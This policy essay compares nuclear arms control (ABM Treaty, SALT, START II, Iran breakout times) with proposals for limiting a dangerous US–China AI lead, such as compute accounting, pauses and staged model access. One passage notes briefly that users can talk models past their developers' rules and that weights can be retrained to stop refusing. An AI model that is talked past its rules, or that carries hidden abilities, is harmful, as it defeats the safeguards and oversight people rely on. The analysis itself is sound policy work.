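The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which of them should make concessions first. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened itself to inspection and gave up its own programme. The Soviet government wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other to keep its promise later. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never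 took effect. Changing the order of the steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin wanted a bomb and may have been unwilling to accept inspectors on any terms.

The United States could reject preventive war without anyone's agreement. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* rejected it in 1950, and a 1953 Council statement says that American policy "rejects both preventive war and isolation". A 1954 Council summary treated the closing window as a reason to prepare for negotiations before "mutual atomic plenty", when both sides would have large arsenals. Another Council report from Eisenhower's presidency called preventive war unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. It concluded that the government had to reduce the Soviet threat in other ways, such as an arms control agreement with safeguards.

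Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes American self-restraint in the late 1940s as striking, but it probably did little to reassure Soviet leaders. They had no access to secret policy papers but could read speeches by American officials who wanted a war. From 1954 they also heard public threats of massive nuclear retaliation. Rejecting preventive war did not rule out preemption, and American commanders still hoped to strike first if they saw a Soviet attack coming.

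### The agreements of 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

The ABM Treaty reduced each side's fear that the other's missile defences would eventually take away its ability to retaliate. A nationwide defence takes years to build, and a rival that saw one coming would have reason to build more missiles, or even to attack, before it was complete. With only 100 interceptors on each side, a country that expected 200 of its warheads to survive a first strike could be sure that at least half would get through, even if every interceptor worked. The treaty lasted 30 years. The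 United States closed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

The SALT agreement had a serious gap because it counted launchers, not warheads. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and continued after the ABM Treaty removed most of that justification. It eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, so 1,046 launchers carried roughly 6,600 warheads.

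The two governments had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970, but each proposed a ban that suited itself. The United States, which had already tested MIRVs, wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested them, wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The Soviet Union later caught up, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads, so the American decision to use its temporary lead helped create the window of vulnerability that alarmed Americans a few years later. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

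The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each land-based missile to ten warheads. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments largely kept to it until 1986. The limit stopped the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on its largest missiles, but it left in place the ten-warhead missiles that already threatened the American silos.

### START II and the return of missile defence

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, would have gone much further. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* (2022) explains that the treaty banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, eliminated the heaviest of these missiles, and limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, of which submarines could carry up to 1,750. Each side's force would have been smaller and, without MIRVs in silos, harder to destroy.

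START II never entered into force. The United States ratified it in 1996 but did not ratify a 1997 protocol that gave both sides until the end of 2007 to finish the cuts. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States approve the protocol and several agreements about the ABM Treaty. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022), Russia's position was that it had accepted START II only on the understanding that the ABM Treaty would survive.

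President George W. Bush's administration thought the ABM Treaty was out of date. In December 2001 it announced that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The next day, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) called the declaration more symbolic than substantive, because START II was unlikely to take effect anyway and the two presidents had just signed a replacement. The new treaty lowered the limit to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but did not ban MIRVs. The United States later chose to put only one warhead on each of its land-based missiles, finishing in 2014, while Russia kept building missiles that carried several.

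The United States justified leaving the ABM Treaty mainly by arguing that countries such as North Korea might soon have a few long-range missiles. A small defence could reduce that danger. But Russia and China had to consider how the same defence might grow, and how well it would work against the few missiles they would have left after an American first strike. They could therefore see a measure that narrowed the window for a small attacker as opening one for the United States.

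*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) similarly argues that President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence, $1.7 trillion of spending on new nuclear forces and the lack of serious arms control could together reverse decades of declining nuclear risk.

### Breakout time and the Iran agreement

An agreement can also narrow a window by slowing the change that a rival fears. Negotiators tried to do this with Iran by lengthening its *breakout time*, which usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. If that time is long, other governments can detect cheating and respond before it succeeds, so they have less reason to attack on suspicion.

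Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and engineers measure their work in separative work units. Breakout time is roughly:

work needed for one bomb / (number of centrifuges × work each does per year)

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes that a bomb requires about 4,000 units of work starting from natural uranium, and that each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did 0.79 units a year. The 2015 agreement allowed 5,060 centrifuges to enrich uranium, which together would do about 4,000 units a year, so the breakout time would be one year. If Iran started with enough uranium already enriched to about 3.5 percent, it would need only about 955 more units, because most of the work comes at the beginning.

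| Centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000, the number in October 2015 | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104, all those the agreement let Iran keep installed | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060, those the agreement let Iran use | 12 months | 2.9 months |

By these figures, cutting centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 makes breakout take 1.8 times as long, while removing the low-enriched uranium makes it take about 4.2 times as long. The stockpile therefore mattered more than the centrifuges, though the centrifuges received more attention.

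The agreement with Iran limited both its centrifuges and its enriched uranium. Under the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Breakout time would rise from two or three months to at least a year, and stay there for at least ten years. Inspectors would also monitor uranium mills and centrifuge production, which would make a secret enrichment plant harder to supply. In July 2016 the White House (2016) reported that Iran had shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and dismantled two-thirds of its centrifuges, and that the IAEA had confirmed its compliance.

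The one-year figure was less exact than it sounded. The Washington Institute puts the work for one bomb at 5,000 units, and reports that the American government credited each centrifuge with 0.9 to 1 unit a year, while Iran's figure was 0.66. Combining these figures with the Wisconsin Project's gives a range of 9.5 to 18 months for 5,060 centrifuges. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) predicted before the agreement that this "seemingly tangible metric" would be the main argument for it in Congress.

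The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that the breakout estimate covered only the plants Iran had declared, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The estimate also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. American intelligence thought in 2015 that this would take about a year, but that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium.

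The agreement also created a new deadline. After ten years, Iran could start installing better centrifuges. *Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the agreement, reports that some contributors expected breakout time to return to two or three months by the fifteenth year, while others thought it might fall to a few weeks. A government that distrusted Iran therefore knew roughly when the window would begin to reopen.

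The Iranian window reopened much sooner, because President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the next year. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put breakout time at 3.8 months in February 2020. By 2021 Iran had developed and installed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). In March 2022 an American official estimated that Iran might need as little as a week. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, later told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months when the United States left the agreement to about 12 days, The Express Tribune reported.

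Restoring the broken agreement was harder than reaching it had been, because Iran could not unlearn what it had learned about advanced centrifuges. American officials thought breakout time would stay below a year even if Iran returned to the original limits. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that other countries would have to get used to breakout times of months.

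In May 2025 American military intelligence thought that Iran probably needed less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Israel attacked the next month. The short breakout time made waiting for proof more dangerous, since Iran might have finished enriching the uranium before anyone could respond. But it can't fully explain the attack, because it had been about that short for three years, and Israel had recently weakened Iran's defences.

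After the attack, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon, according to the Miami Herald. *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the second war hardly changed this estimate. The estimate covers building a whole weapon, so it isn't comparable with a breakout time of one week. It is also much harder to check than the estimates made under the agreement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

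### Did treaties only record what survivable forces had achieved?

Sceptics of arms control argue that survivable forces prevented a first strike, and that the treaties only recorded the resulting stalemate. The timing supports them. The United States had all 41 of its missile submarines by 1967, five years before SALT limited anything. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. SALT then froze launchers at about the numbers each side already had or was building, and left out MIRVs, the most important new weapon.

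Preble and Ruiz partly agree. They argue that a country needs only a secure second strike and that more weapons add no security. But they still think arms control matters, because a government that keeps building beyond this point looks as if it is preparing to attack.

One reply to the sceptics is that retaliatory forces do not stay survivable by themselves. Preble and Ruiz cite Austin Long and Brendan Green, who argue that these forces were more vulnerable than most people assumed. They also cite Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who wrote in 2006 that the United States had achieved or was about to achieve nuclear primacy over its rivals. If these scholars are right, a rival might have had only a few missiles left after an American first strike, and a limit on missile defences would have mattered a great deal.

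The different histories of missile defence and MIRVs also suggest that treaties had some effect. Negotiators discussed both in the same talks, but limited missile defences and not MIRVs. Neither country built a nationwide defence while the ABM Treaty lasted, but both deployed thousands of MIRV warheads. Technology explains part of the difference, though. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, so they were easier to give up.

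Governments kept worrying about the future even after they had survivable forces. Milne (2017) writes that nuclear rivals can either accept that each will remain vulnerable to the other or try to escape that condition. American governments often tried to escape it, and Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, concludes that their policy from Truman to the first President Bush was a continuous search for superiority. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the leading theories still don't fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons. A treaty could at least limit what each side had to fear from the other's search for superiority.

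Wohlstetter thought that protected forces and arms control agreements supported each other. If two countries each have ten vulnerable missiles and one secretly builds 20 more, it might be able to destroy the other's force and win. If each has 500 well-protected warheads, 20 hidden missiles hardly matter, so inspectors do not have to find everything. The Baruch Plan would have faced the hardest version of this problem, because a few hidden bombs could have been decisive in a world otherwise without nuclear weapons.

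The sceptics' argument is strongest for the superpowers after the 1960s, when both could retaliate. It does not apply to Iran, which had no nuclear force to protect. Other governments wanted to keep Iran from ever getting one, so they could not rely on a secure Iranian deterrent to narrow the window. An agreement on limits and inspections lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year without a war, and the time fell to about a week after the agreement broke down.

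## What would narrow an AI window?

An AI window would be less dangerous if the leader's advantage were smaller, if the balance shifted more slowly, if the weaker side could still respond, or if each side knew more about the other. People have proposed ways to bring about each of these changes, but each would require different governments and companies to act.

| Measure | What it would change | Who has to act | How it could fail | Status in December 2026 |
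|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI projects and society harder to disable | The weaker side's ability to respond | The exposed country and its companies | The rival's weapons improve faster than the defences | Proposed as a national strategy |
| Promising not to exploit a lead | What rivals expect of the leader | The leader | Breaking the promise pays more than keeping it | Proposed |
| Pausing AI development under inspection | The speed of the shift | Both leading countries | One side hides chips, or learns to need fewer | Proposed |
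| Keeping military AI distinct from civilian AI | What each side knows | A small group of states and companies | Cheating brings too large an advantage | Proposed |
| Giving defenders the strongest models first | The size of the advantage | The leading companies | Attackers catch up before the defenders finish | In use |
| Showing models to a government before release | What that government knows | Companies and their government | Companies rely on models they never release | In use in the United States |

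### Surviving a rival's lead

A country can prepare for a rival's lead without the rival's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller propose a plan for this, which they call AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whoever gets ahead. They don't want it to slow AI down or to stake its safety on winning the race.

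An attack that delayed a country by four months would wipe out a three-month lead. If spare data centres cut the delay to one month, the country would still be two months ahead, and the attacker would have risked a war to gain only one month.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project: protecting the project, threatening the attacker and reassuring the rival.

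Protection includes hiding data centres, hardening them, intercepting missiles and keeping spares. A country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can target any weak point that remains. Protection also deters less when attacks are cheap. An invasion with a 2 percent chance of success would be foolish, but a hacking attempt that costs $1 million is worth making at the same odds if success is worth more than $50 million. Mueller also counts striking the rival's weapons first as a form of protection, though he warns that this could start a major war.

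Threatening retaliation may cost less, at least for a country that already pays for large armed forces. Such threats work best against an attack that nobody could hide, such as a missile strike on dozens of data centres. A government is less likely to risk war over a small act of sabotage, and it can't retaliate until it knows who was responsible. Threatening only the attacker's AI industry may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it might gladly accept damage to both sides' projects.

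Reassurance discourages an attack by making peace more attractive, rather than by making the attack look worse. Joint research or more openness might persuade Chinese leaders that they could live with an American lead. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks benefits work best when they depend on the other side's continued good behavior.

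These approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and sharing technology to reduce suspicion may help the rival attack. Mueller thinks spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks conflict least with the other approaches. But private companies own most American data centres, and they may not want to pay for spare capacity they hope never to use.

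Rideout also depends on defences keeping up with the rival's weapons. Spare data centres would not help much against a rival that could disarm the country within weeks.

### A promise not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise is part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Each country would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-related disasters, for example by protecting power grids and training people to work without them.

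Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He relies more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and reach some fields years before others, so that no single moment would make an attack seem necessary. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment approaching.

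If he is wrong about the speed, the promise would be hardest to keep exactly when it mattered. His strategy also has a tension, because two countries that each invest heavily to avoid falling behind may look to each other as if they are racing to get ahead.

### A promise not to exploit a lead

While Mazarr's promise restrains the country that is behind, Patell and Guest examine one that restrains the leader, an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival. They ask what could make a rival believe it, and compare four kinds of cost a government can accept to show it is serious.

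- *Tying hands* means accepting a cost that the government pays only if it breaks its promise, such as a ruined reputation.
- A *sunk cost* is one that the government pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is partly a sunk cost.
- An *installment cost* is one that it will pay later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.
- A *reducible cost* is one that it pays now and can recover by keeping its promise.

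Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its lead and nothing by holding back. The table shows its payoff if each kind of cost were 120.

| Kind of cost | Result if it keeps its promise | Result if it exploits its lead | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | Exploits |
| Tying hands | 0 | −20 | Keeps its promise |
| Sunk cost | −120 | −20 | Exploits |
| Installment cost | −120 | −20 | Exploits |
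| Reducible cost | 0 | −20 | Keeps its promise |

Sunk and installment costs fail because they lower both results equally. They do not even help a rival tell a peaceful government from an aggressive one. If a preventive war would cost either kind of government 30, a peaceful one would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war would also let it exploit its lead. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the peaceful one.

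Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the penalty for breaking a promise is larger than the gain. The shift in power is most damaging here, because the penalty must still deter a government that has become far stronger. A sum that matters today might be trivial after an AI boom. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the country gained from it.

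The type shift problem, in which a peaceful leader later turns aggressive, separately limits when a rival should wait. Suppose the rival would lose 30 by attacking now and 150 if the leader later exploited its advantage. If *p* is the chance that the leader turns aggressive, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 150*p*. The rival should therefore wait only if *p* is at most 30/150, or 20 percent.

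### Why a temporary lead helps, and when it doesn't

A temporary lead makes the promise easier to believe because the leader has to keep the promise only until the rival catches up. If the leader has a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance rises to 19 percent over two years and 27 percent over three. In the example above, the rival could tolerate a two-year lead but not a three-year one. The strongest American and Chinese models are currently a few months apart, so the risk from a change of leadership would be small.

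A shorter lead also usually brings smaller gains, so a smaller penalty can outweigh them. The threat of a penalty is more believable, because other countries will recover the power to impose it. A government that expects to need allies and trading partners again in a year has a reason to keep its word.

But a closing window also gives the leader a reason to break its promise. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government fears letting its rival catch up. If it expects to lose 30 by doing so, keeping the promise is worth −30 instead of 0, and the penalty for breaking it must exceed 130 instead of 100 to deter the government.

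Which effect is larger depends on whether the leader could use its advantage to stop the rival from catching up. If it could, it would have to act before the lead ended, but otherwise a short lead offers little temptation. A promise is therefore most believable when the lead is short and can't be made permanent, although rivals also need the promise least in that case.

### Sovereignty clauses, guarantees and deposits

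Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents where developers describe how their AI should behave. An AI that followed such a clause would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The clause would be a useful signal even if officials could get around it, because removing it would take some effort and might become public.

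A much stronger version would be a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make it impossible for the leader to exploit its advantage. The leader could build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or always refuses to use them. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users can still persuade models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

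A rival would also have to check that the leader had no other powerful AI hidden. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent materials or methods that people could use to build them, and it might help create a successor that did not refuse. A guarantee that passed from each system to the next would solve the problem of successors, but it would make AI harder to correct if the developers had made a mistake. The guarantee could therefore reassure rivals but increase the danger that people lose control of AI.

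Deposits look more practical. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. The possible loss of the chips is a reducible cost, so it does not depend on voters or reputation.

The deposit still has to be worth more to a government than exploiting its lead. If exploiting the lead is worth 100, losing chips worth 40 will not stop it. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival. If it were due to get them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then. Even so, a deposit that lasted well beyond the arrival of powerful AI could give rivals time to catch up.

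Patell and Guest consider two further devices, which they call very speculative. One is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. The other is a mechanism that automatically disables important American assets if the United States strikes first. They compare this mechanism with the 2015 Iran agreement, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Both devices need sensors that neither side can fool. A simpler device, such as a missile that switches itself off inside a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check.

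Ordinary laws could add smaller penalties. For example, Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

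### Why AI resists arms control

Each side has less need to rely on promises if it can see what the other is building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same AI can plan deliveries or coordinate drones, so inspectors can't tell a military project from a civilian one without looking closely at its code, data and uses. But AI is so widespread that close inspection could also reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

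Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because nuclear technology is fairly isolated. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, at least for general-purpose models.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members agreed to mark military systems with digital watermarks, run them on special hardware, or develop them on separate networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to buy military AI from its members. Governments have made weapons more recognisable before, though for other reasons. Missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the early 1960s, but they became easier to tell apart once the superpowers put missiles in remote silos and kept space rockets above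 ground.

Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year by staying outside it.

The cartel is seriously limited as a way to narrow a dangerous window. Vaynman and Volpe say it can work only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings only a limited gain, and the first country to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. These conditions exclude the case governments fear most. The cartel might also miss the main source of an advantage, because a watermark on a military drone would reveal little about a civilian model that was about to transform AI research.

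### Counting chips

Inspectors might learn enough through *compute accounting*, which doesn't require reading anyone's code. They estimate how much computing a country's AI chips have done and check that its declared projects account for nearly all of it.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner can account for 95 percent of them. The 360,000 unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a banned training run that needs two million, but after six months at the same rate the unexplained total would be 2.16 million.

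Even the declared part is hard to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a chip may use less than 1 percent of its capacity or around 90 percent, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. Sensors outside the chip can't easily measure this. If an owner claims that a job ran at 30 percent of capacity when it could have run at 60, half of the declared chip-hours are available for other jobs. Inspectors can rerun samples of the declared work to look for such false claims.

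Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into controlling the chips inspectors know about, keeping track of new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could already control known chips well enough, if only by turning off their power. Keeping track of new chips is also manageable, because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced lithography machines, one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the memory.

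Hidden chips are the weak point in monitoring AI computing power. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million in China. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten sites just below that threshold could together hold about 100,000 chips.

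Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe's because it covers only what is technically possible, not whether governments would accept inspectors in every large data centre. They expect hidden chips to become a bigger problem as better methods reduce the number needed to build a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well as chips, warning that ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. It also argues for starting soon, while large secret government data centres probably do not yet exist.

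Governments might agree to all this only after a frightening accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one such scenario, in which countries manage to delete every copy of a dangerous AI system and then agree to limit new training runs.

### How long would a pause hold?

Suppose two equally advanced countries agree to pause AI development, but both keep installing chips for ordinary uses. One later secretly resumes development using a share *f* of the chips it has by then. How long would it need to gain a dangerous lead, and could the other country respond in time?

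The answer depends on how much chips speed up research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips only double it. Gan also assumes that the number of chips doubles every six months, which doubles the possible speed of research every year. If a dangerous lead is six months of progress at the speed before the pause, a country that resumes after *t* months needs:

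6 / (√f × 2^(t/12)) months

The pause holds as long as this exceeds the time the other country needs to notice and respond. The last column of the table uses an assumed six months for that response time.

| Share of chips secretly in use | Breakout time at the start | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause | How long the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 months | 4.2 months | 2.1 months | 6 months |
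| 25% | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 9.5 months | 4.7 months | 20 months |
| 1% | 60 months | 30 months | 15 months | 40 months |

Small hidden stocks of chips are more useful than their size suggests, because 1 percent of the chips gives 10 percent of the speed. But other countries would notice if a country put all its chips back to work. If its rival needed only one month to respond, the pause would hold against this kind of open breakout for 31 months.

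Faster detection helps a great deal. If the other country could notice and respond to a secret breakout in three months instead of six, every figure in the last column would rise by 12 months. If chips doubled every nine months, as Epoch estimates they have recently, the pause in each row would hold for 50% longer.

Tracking new chips would help even more. If a country could hide a tenth of its chips at the start of the pause but none of the later ones, its breakout would take 19 months whenever it began, so the pause would not weaken with time. The calculation leaves out improvements in research methods, which would shorten the breakout, and assumes that the cheating country adds no chips once it has started.

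Gan's own model also includes the cost of monitoring and what each country gains from cooperating. In it, a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. After a 24-month pause, it would need 5.7 months. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement.

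These dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains and losses, so they are not forecasts. They may also be too optimistic, because the model's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the loss of secrets, which Vaynman and Volpe consider the main obstacle. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or strict limits on new chips. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cap chip production.

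A pause can also make each week of a lead over rivals count for more in the next window, because progress is faster afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a developer resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped, so it moves through the next stages faster. In the paper's main scenario, this reduces total risk because the developer spends less time at each dangerous stage. It could instead increase total risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress.

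### Using the lead for defence

A leader can also use its head start to make its advantage less harmful. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, which gave them about five months before an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities appeared. Anthropic still limits who can use its Mythos models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

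Staged access narrows a window only if defenders can repair the software faults they find. Suppose they find 10,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers get a similar model five months later. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerabilities every two months, about 1,800 are left by then. If fixing half takes six months, about 5,600 are left. Paying for repairs might therefore do more good than holding the model back for another month.

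The same work can look threatening from abroad, because a list of unrepaired faults is also a list of ways to attack, and a foreign government without access can't tell how the leader will use it. Sharing the repairs with everyone would help, since most countries run much of the same software.

Staged access is also easy to start or abandon because it takes only one company's decision. The defenders' head start would end as soon as a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone.

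### What governments did in 2026

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

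Early access could give officials time to warn the operators of power grids or hospitals about a model's hacking abilities. It does less to narrow the window between countries, because it gives China no information about American progress. A company can also use a model for its own research for months before it plans a release. Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works, since the government was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

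The European Union has clearer legal powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). But some lawyers think the law's research exemption applies to tests of unreleased models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). If they are right, the law does not cover the models most likely to give a company a hidden lead.

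On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British law.

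The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most to an AI window. Its effect would depend on what the independent checks covered. Inspectors who could visit data centres and count chips would give a government better evidence of whether a rival was about to pull ahead. If companies only had to report accidents, governments would learn more about how often AI escapes control than about who is in the lead.
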